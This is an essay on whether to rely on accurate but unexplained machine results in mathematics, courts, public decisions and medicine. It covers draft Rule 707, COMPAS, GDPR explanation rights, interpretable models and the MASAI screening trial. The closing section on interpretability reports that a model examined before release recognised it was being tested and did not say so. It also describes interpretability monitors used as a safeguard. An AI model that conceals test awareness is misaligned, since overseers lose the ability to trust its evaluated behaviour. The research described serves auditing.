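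The committee withheld OpenAI's material from other mathematicians for a few weeks while it checked the proof and its attribution. The main formal proof came out on 10 November, after weeks of frustration among mathematicians (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because the result can then appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they decided the same group shouldn't both set and apply the policy, and on 25 November they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed.

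### Answers without explanations

Mathematicians understand some AI proofs better than others. When OpenAI's chatbot settled an 80-year-old geometry problem in May 2026, experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three results announced in November according to how well people had digested them. One had a readable proof, another had a clear strategy but needed rewriting, and the Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

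In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think that a mathematical solution has to be both logically correct and intelligible, so a formal proof alone gives an answer but not yet a solution. They apply the same standard to people, since a brilliant argument with gaps can also hold mathematics back. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a traditional proof lets you check a theorem for yourself, at least in principle, without trusting anyone.

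The principle is far from how mathematicians work. Its proponents acknowledge that mathematicians routinely rely on colleagues' results from other areas, and few people could ever check a proof that draws on several fields. Their stronger point is that someone who understands why a theorem is true may be able to adapt the idea to another problem, and a certificate of correctness doesn't help with that.

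A proof nobody understands still lets people use the theorem. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π), for every x ≥ 2,657. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, out of nearly 38 billion primes. Mathematicians can now state this and many other results without assuming the hypothesis. If they refused the proof until somebody understood it, they would have to restore that assumption, and the results would be no more accurate.

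A better argument for refusal, and a social one, is that an answer can spoil the search for ideas. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. Engineers can already predict most flows well enough, so the problem's value lay mostly in the methods people would invent to solve it. Mathematicians might therefore do better without the answer for a while.

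It is hard to act on, though, because a single company can spoil the problem for everyone by publishing the answer. Mathematicians have mostly proposed changing what they reward. Tao said in a lecture quoted by McBurnett that their culture should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to credit new explanations as they have credited new proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the Riemann announcement historic but gave no date for awarding its $1 million prize. It wrote that its principles concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Mathematicians can therefore use the theorem immediately, before the institute awards the prize.

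Withholding a prize until people understand a proof gives someone a reason to explain it. None of these proposals treats the missing explanation as evidence that the theorem is false. In mathematics, a lack of understanding is a drawback, but it isn't by itself a reason to doubt the theorem. A hospital has to be more careful, because a validation study covers only patients like the ones it tested. Doctors who don't know why the network worked can't tell whether it will work for a new group of patients, so they need to test it again.

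## Refusing unexplained machine results in courts and public decisions

At a trial, lawyers test an expert's opinion by asking what data she used, what she left out and who is paying her. They can't question a computer program, and if the program is opaque, its developers may not know why it gave a particular answer.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a machine's output can mislead a jury in ways comparable to hearsay, even though the machine has no intentions. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust it because the person who made it may have lied, expressed herself badly or made a mistake, and the jury never sees anyone question her.

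A machine's makers may have designed it to give false results, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The output may also be correct but easy to misread. A DNA program might report that a result is a million times more probable if the sample came from the defendant, and jurors might take this for the odds that he is guilty. A program can also get the analysis wrong because someone entered bad data, made a coding error or built in an assumption that doesn't fit the case.

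In a New York murder case in 2016, two programs analysed the same DNA from under the victim's fingernail. One linked it to the defendant, Oral Hillary, and the other found no statistical support for a match. If two human experts had disagreed, a lawyer could have asked them why. The judge excluded the result that favoured the prosecution because the state crime laboratory hadn't run its own tests of that program. The judge later acquitted Hillary.

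Roth proposed testing machine evidence in ways that suit machines better than cross-examination does, and did not conclude that courts should exclude it. The defence could get access to the program before trial, run it with different inputs and check whether it had previously given inconsistent results. These tests also work on an opaque model because they require only its outputs.

### Draft Rule 707

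Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American federal judge lets the jury hear a human expert's opinion only if it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on enough data and a reliable method. The rule also covers an expert who used AI to form her opinion. But it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output through a technician who merely "pressed the button", or with a written certificate and no witness. Such a certificate shows that a printout came from the machine, but not that the printout is correct.

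Draft Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the May 2026 version. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules. The rule would apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee an example of when the rule might apply. A tool that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns in those contents or infer who is close to whom, the output is an opinion.

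The party offering the evidence would have to show four things:

1. It will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury.
2. It is based on enough facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The system applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

These are the same requirements that human experts have to meet. The draft adds a presumption that the party must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of the last three points, such as convincing validation tests. The committee had considered two stricter versions, one that always required an expert to satisfy the judge and another that also required an expert at trial. Its members preferred the more flexible draft, partly because some AI output may become easy to verify without an expert. The party would also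 have to notify the other side in time to prepare a response. Facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance taken from Google Maps, would be exempt.

In a note to guide judges, the committee wrote that if nobody can explain how an opaque model reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The committee compares this to a human expert who relies on experience and has to explain why that experience is a good enough basis for the opinion.

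Under the draft, opacity counts against a result only because it casts doubt on the result's reliability. Proof that an opaque model is accurate could therefore get its result admitted, whereas the exclusion of a gun found in an unlawful search doesn't depend on whether the gun is real.

### A face match offered by a technician

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a pharmacy. A police technician feeds one frame into a face-recognition program, which searches a million driver's licence photographs and returns a name. She can tell the court how she ran the search, but she doesn't know how the program compares faces. The draft rule would apply because a human examiner who concluded that two pictures showed the same man would be giving expert testimony.

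| What prosecutors must show | Evidence that might be enough | A likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It helps the jury** | The program can compare details that jurors would miss | Jurors can see the resemblance for themselves |
| **Enough data** | The frame shows most of the face, and the training photographs included many people like the defendant | A cap hides the forehead |
| **Reliable method** | Independent tests found a low error rate | Only the manufacturer has tested the program |
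| **Reliable application** | The tests used dark frames from similar cameras | The tests used passport photographs |

A program with a low error rate can still produce many false matches in a large search. Suppose tests show that it wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If the police compare the robber with one suspect, a false match is unlikely. But a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches on average, even if the robber's photograph wasn't in the collection. A test of single comparisons therefore isn't enough to validate a match found by searching a million photographs.

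If the program is a neural network that nobody can explain, the technician alone can't satisfy the judge, and prosecutors would need an expert on how the developers trained and tested it. It is less clear whether they could instead use the exception for validation tests offered without an expert. Under the note, such tests can generally replace an expert, but when results are unexplained, an expert is expected to describe the training. A judge who read the two passages together could reasonably insist on an expert.

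If the judge admits the match, the expert might not have to appear again before the jury. Defence lawyers could present their own expert, other test data or searches in which the program had given inconsistent answers. The committee accepts that jurors may still find it harder to weigh a machine's output than the testimony of someone they have watched under questioning. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

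If the judge excludes the match, the police can still use it as a lead, because the draft rule covers only what a party presents at trial. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. A program had matched an old licence photograph of him to footage from the shop, and a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft had picked him out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors dropped the case before trial, so an evidence rule would not have protected him. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

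### Objections to the draft

The judiciary's committee on rules of practice and procedure, which supervises Furman's committee, voted in June 2025 to publish an earlier version of Rule 707, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, 59 written comments arrived by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it if it was revised, and 27 opposed it.

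Many of the objections were about scope. The published version covered "machine-generated" evidence and exempted "simple scientific instruments". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee responded by limiting the draft to artificial intelligence, but it borrowed a definition from a 2020 Act of Congress that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. A spreadsheet that adds up points to predict who will miss a court date might qualify, even though anyone could follow its arithmetic.

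Critics also feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that its wording would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence, because it set out a way to do so without an expert. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Her argument is stronger, at least after the May revision, because the revised draft presumes that an expert is necessary. Without the rule, a judge may let a technician present a machine's conclusion without ever applying the test for experts.

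The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would rather have no Rule 707. It argued that parties weren't yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with her that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases. Both sides have a stake, since the department's prosecutors would have to pay for the experts and the defenders' clients would benefit from them.

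Business interests were more worried about the burden on companies that have to go to court. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporations and the lawyers who defend them, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the rules were needed at all before asking how to write them. But the American College of Trial Lawyers, in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

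People disagreed about how to establish accuracy, who should pay for that and whether judges needed a new rule. None of the objectors argued that a court should refuse an accurate result because nobody understands it.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comments. It planned an autumn session with technical experts and practising lawyers on both Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting began with deepfakes, and that Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had seen a lawyer challenge a recording or image as a deepfake.

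The session did not produce a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in the autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, despite vivid examples of the risks. Furman had told the committee in May that even a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and that waiting another year would delay it to December 2029. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

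### A sentence and a teacher's score

Outside the law of evidence, officials also use machine results to make decisions about people. Two American cases from 2016 and 2017 show how courts first dealt with people who couldn't find out how a program had scored them. In both, the main obstacle was a company's trade secrets, which a court could have ordered it to disclose.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company wouldn't disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors.

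In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, since it came from public records and his own answers. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and required them to explain what else supports the sentence. Each report must also carry a warning that the method is secret, that Wisconsin hadn't yet checked the scores against its own population, and that some studies had found the program rated minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

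These restrictions are hard to enforce. As with inadmissible evidence, a judge who has seen a high score may give a longer sentence because of it while sincerely believing that the crime was the reason.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district rated them with a program that compared their pupils' test results with predicted results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company kept its calculations secret, even from the district, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the information available. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it wouldn't promptly correct it, because that would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

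The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed part of its case to go to trial. He rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use constitutionally. The Constitution requires only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, and even a crude measure of teaching can meet that standard. But he thought the teachers might win on procedural grounds, because a person facing dismissal is entitled to a fair chance to challenge the reasons for it, and the teachers couldn't check whether the district had scored them correctly.

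Smith didn't think the company had to reveal its secrets. If a public agency makes such important decisions with an algorithm that people can't check, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy. His reasoning goes further than *Loomis* and would also apply to a neural network that no disclosure could make understandable. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The case never reached trial, so Smith's view didn't become a final judgment.

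### European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a more direct right to know how a machine reached a decision about them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring business, suggested the customer might not pay. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this conclusion. The court held that the business had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form the customer could understand. A complicated formula or a list of every step wouldn't be enough,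 but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

A company can show how different data would have changed the result even if nobody can follow its model. Like the reasons owed to credit applicants, this kind of explanation can miss facts that matter only in combination. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The court held that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

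The GDPR also generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise a business could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the program recommended.

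Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. A person can use this right if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right would cover one made by a benefits officer who considered a model's score along with other evidence. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

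The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). People probably can't rely on Article 86 before then either, because although it is in a different chapter from most of those rules, it depends on their definition of a high-risk system.

Article 86 requires less explanation of an opaque model than its title, a right to explanation, suggests. A benefits office could tell a claimant that a fraud score prompted an investigation, and that the office stopped her payments because investigators found undeclared income. She would learn the main elements of the decision even if nobody could explain the score. If the office had stopped her payments because of the score alone, it would find it much harder to give her a meaningful explanation.

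### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Courts and lawmakers have had three concerns about unexplained results. The result may be wrong, the person affected may be unable to contest it, and the program or its maker may be making a decision that belongs to someone else. Draft Rule 707 deals almost entirely with the first, and good enough evidence of accuracy would remove that concern.

The ability to contest a decision is also partly a safeguard against error. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and can choose between two models whose only mistakes are wrongful refusals. People who know why the office refused them can get three-quarters of these mistakes corrected on appeal, while people who don't know can get only a quarter corrected.

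| | Mistakes at first | Corrected on appeal | Mistakes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Opaque model, 98% accurate** | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| **Explainable model, 96% accurate** | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The explainable model is less accurate but leaves fewer people wrongly refused after appeals. A validation study of the model alone would not show this, because it doesn't measure what happens on appeal. The advantage would disappear if the opaque model reached about 98.7% accuracy. It would then make 133 mistakes, and roughly 100 would remain after appeals, the same as with the explainable model. To that extent, the argument for contestability is another argument about reliability.

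American courts mostly treat it this way. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a judge decides how much of a hearing someone is owed by considering what that person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and the government's interest, including the expense of additional safeguards. A more accurate procedure weakens the person's claim to those safeguards.

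But some of the claim remains. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that the pupils had a right to a hearing even if they deserved their suspensions, since people have an interest in being heard before the state acts against them. If the suspensions were justified, however, the pupils could recover no more than a dollar in damages.

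In criminal trials the right to question a witness is much stronger. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a man was tried for assault, and the trial judge let the jury hear a recording of his wife's statement to police because the judge considered it trustworthy. She didn't testify, so her husband's lawyer couldn't question her. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that cross-examination is meant to test reliability, but held that a judge's confidence in a statement can't replace that test. This is the nearest American evidence law comes to refusing an opaque result despite good evidence that it is right. Courts have generally not applied the principle to information a machine generates by itself, because they don't consider a machine a witness. Roth argued that they sometimes should, with access to the program and the chance to test it in place of cross-examination.

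Contestability covers law as well as facts. A claimant may accept everything in her file but argue that the office has misunderstood the law, for example by treating a lodger as a partner. A model trained on the office's past decisions could predict its answers perfectly and repeat the same legal mistake every time. To challenge the mistake, she needs to know that the lodger was the reason for the refusal.

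A public body can keep the model and still meet this objection if it lets her ask for a new decision from a person who gives reasons. The official reviewing her case could then explain the refusal even if nobody could explain the model. This works only if the official actually reconsiders the case. It is also expensive, and if the model is more accurate than the officials, some reviews will replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

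The third objection concerns who has the authority to decide. Even a perfect prediction that Loomis would reoffend wouldn't settle how much punishment he deserved for his past crimes. Wisconsin gives that decision to a judge, who must weigh the seriousness of the offence as well as the danger to the public. The company behind COMPAS had no authority to make that decision, however accurate its program was. For the same reason, a school board must answer to voters for the kind of teaching it rewards, even if a contractor's scores measure that teaching exactly.

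Opacity makes this problem worse, because an official who can't follow a model has little basis for overruling it and may approve whatever it recommends. But officials may also leave their decisions to a model that everyone can follow. If the company had sold Wisconsin a one-page table of points and judges had set sentences by adding them up, Loomis could have checked every number, but a private company would still have decided how long he went to prison.

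## What is lost by refusing opaque models, and by relying on them

How much we would lose by banning opaque models depends on what we would use instead. A judge who gave up COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, could replace it with three short rules that predict new arrests about as well. A breast clinic that gave up its AI might have to return to having two radiologists read every scan, and would probably find fewer cancers.

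### Three rules in place of 130 factors

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people are too quick to assume opaque models are more accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, she finds that simple methods often do as well as complicated ones. One of her examples uses records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

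- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- of any age with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two models give similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must correct the predictions for at least 1% of people. With 10,000 people, CORELS would leave out a fourth rule that corrected only 80 mistakes. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a list that people can read.

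Short lists of factors are also easier to apply correctly. Clerks make typing errors when they enter the answers COMPAS needs. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, 73% of people scored on 130 factors will have at least one wrong entry, compared with 3% of people scored on three.

COMPAS is a poor test of whether opacity improves accuracy. Its method is secret, but Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine learning is no better than readable models at predicting reoffending.

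She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But because the team could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. After they corrected these and tried again, their most accurate models were simple ones.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well, so the ban would not reduce accuracy. The other would make anyone introducing an opaque model report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would show the public how much accuracy would be lost by banning the opaque one. Neither law would stop a hospital from using an opaque model that was better than every alternative. In 2018, Rudin had not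 yet found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

### Newer comparisons

Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested her view on a larger scale in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025). They compared seven readable models, which add up a separate score for each fact, with seven commonly used methods on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for tabular data.

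Newer opaque methods may restore the accuracy advantage of opaque models. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat the best existing methods, even after those had been tuned for hours. But the comparison scaled the scores so that the best method on each table got 1 and the worst got 0, which makes it hard to tell how many more people TabPFN would classify correctly.

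Images are harder for readable models. In 2024 Rudin and her colleagues tested one, AsymMirai, on mammograms (breast x-rays) from 81,824 patients. It is an alternative to Mirai, an opaque network that predicts who will develop breast cancer. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts and shows where they are. The researchers measured accuracy by how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient who developed cancer than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

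| Prediction | Mirai | AsymMirai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cancer within one year** | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| **Cancer within five years** | 0.71 | 0.66 |

When predicting cancer within a year, AsymMirai would rank about 21 pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with 16 for Mirai. It is also only partly readable, because a neural network still picks out the features it compares. Some clinics might accept the extra errors in order to see where the risk lies.

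These results are compatible. Lenders and parole boards mostly use tabular data and may lose little by insisting on an interpretable model, apart from what they lose separately by barring predictors. Radiologists, who work from images, could lose more.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested opaque AI in a large randomised trial. Lund University's MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. With AI, a commercial system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

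Earlier results, described in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, showed that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening can pick up slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not always useful. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

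| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of all these cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of women without cancer correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline is too strong. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the groups had only 82 and 93 cases, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to test whether AI made screening worse by more than a small margin, and it found that AI did not, which is why HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) uses the word "noninferior". The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, but that comparison is based on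 even fewer cases.

The evidence that screening with the system found more cancers is stronger. If the same rates held for a million women, a health service that refused the system would find about 1,400 fewer cancers in that round of screening and need many more hours of radiologists' time. The trial did not measure how many lives the earlier diagnoses saved.

A radiologist still read every scan and could look at any area the system had marked. The trial therefore supports giving opaque advice to an expert who can check it against the image, but it can't show what would happen if the machine decided alone. It also didn't test a readable system, which might have produced some of the same benefit, because the only comparison was with using no AI.

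### The pneumonia model

MASAI tested what happened when clinics used the system. Most validation studies only test a model's predictions against old records, and a model can pass that test and still be dangerous to use.

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, which scored 0.86 on the measure used for the mammogram models. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact a fixed weight, scored 0.77.

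Another researcher had trained a program on the same data to write rules in plain words. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they worked out what had happened:

1. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
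3. The models used facts known when a patient arrived, which included asthma but not the treatment that followed.
4. The models therefore treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and a hospital that relied on them would have sent these patients home.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital treats pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records gives these patients a 5% risk of death. When researchers test it on other records from the same hospital, the prediction looks exactly right, because 5% of the asthma patients in those records died too. If the hospital relies on this prediction and sends the next 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of 50.

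More records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they would all have come from patients who got intensive care. The prediction was correct about who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it.

The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected what it had learned about asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about.

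In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with five colleagues. They used a readable model that calculates a patient's risk like this:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

Each f is a graph showing how much one fact raises or lowers the score. A few terms cover pairs of facts, which is enough to reproduce the fever network introduced at the start. Fever adds 1 point, rash adds 1 point, and having both subtracts 2. A patient with only one symptom scores 1 and a patient with both scores 0, as in the network, but a doctor can now see why.

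On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, this model scored 0.857. A random forest, an opaque method that combines hundreds of decision trees, scored 0.846. The asthma graph immediately showed that the model gave patients with asthma a misleadingly low risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Doctors could delete or redraw a misleading graph without retraining the model.

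A readable model helps only if somebody recognises the mistake. Doctors objected to the asthma rule because they already knew about asthma. If the misleading fact had been an unfamiliar genetic marker, they might have accepted it as a discovery. A randomised trial can reveal a mistake that nobody suspected, but a trial of the pneumonia models would have meant sending some asthma patients home.

People can sometimes catch such a mistake without understanding the whole model. Rudin describes a neural network for reading x-rays that relied on the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word helped the network predict disease without using the image of the lungs. She thinks even an imperfect explanation would have revealed this.

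### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argues that people build up a kind of debt when they take answers first and leave the explanations for later. A hospital takes on this debt when it uses a model without knowing why it works. Aspirin is an older example. It was developed in 1897, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1995. Zittrain thinks machine learning will spread this way of working from medicine to nearly everything else, and he has three worries about it.

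People who rely on an unexplained system can't predict how it will handle unusual cases, even if they know it is accurate on ordinary ones. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that it still looked like the same cat, but Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Similar tricks work on systems that examine skin for cancer, and a dishonest clinic could use them to claim insurance payments.

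Systems can also affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two Amazon sellers were offering a used book about flies for more than $1.7 million. One seller's program always set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other seller charged 127.059% of the first seller's price. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.2684 (0.9983 × 1.27059). At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after about 41 rounds.

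Opacity didn't cause this, since both rules were very simple, and Eisen could work them out from a few days of prices. If two neural networks had been setting the prices, he might never have learned why they were rising. Testing everything in advance also soon becomes impossible. Twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million ways, and without a theory of how each one works, it is hard to know which combinations to test.

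Zittrain's third worry is that companies will be satisfied with answers without explanations. They hold much of the data, and if they don't publish it, academics who might have found an explanation can't look for one.

Zittrain's examples mostly involve systems that interfere with each other. Unexplained models could also fail at the same time for a common reason. Suppose fifty hospitals use models trained on images from one make of scanner, and the manufacturer replaces it. All fifty models could become less accurate in the same month. Fifty doctors relying on their own judgment would still make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

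According to Zittrain, a theory gives people advance warning, because they notice when it stops working. Hospitals can get a warning without a theory by comparing predictions with what happens to patients. This works well for next-day forecasts, but a model that predicts cancer within five years could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

He accepts the use of unexplained answers, and thinks only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he wants society to keep a public record of where it relies on such answers. Companies might have to deposit the data and algorithms behind widely used models where academics could study them, starting with the models whose failure would do the most harm. People could use the models in the meantime, but this helps only if researchers can eventually find the explanations.

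### Whether explanations can come later

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks produce their answers. Two of the largest teams have recently become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific practical problems.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. A complete account has proved difficult to produce, and the team now focuses on work that could make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors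 based on them, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The second reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

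But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate as a reader would understand them, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. Using the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had recognised that it was in a test and hadn't mentioned it. An auditor can use a clue like this even if it doesn't explain everything the model did.

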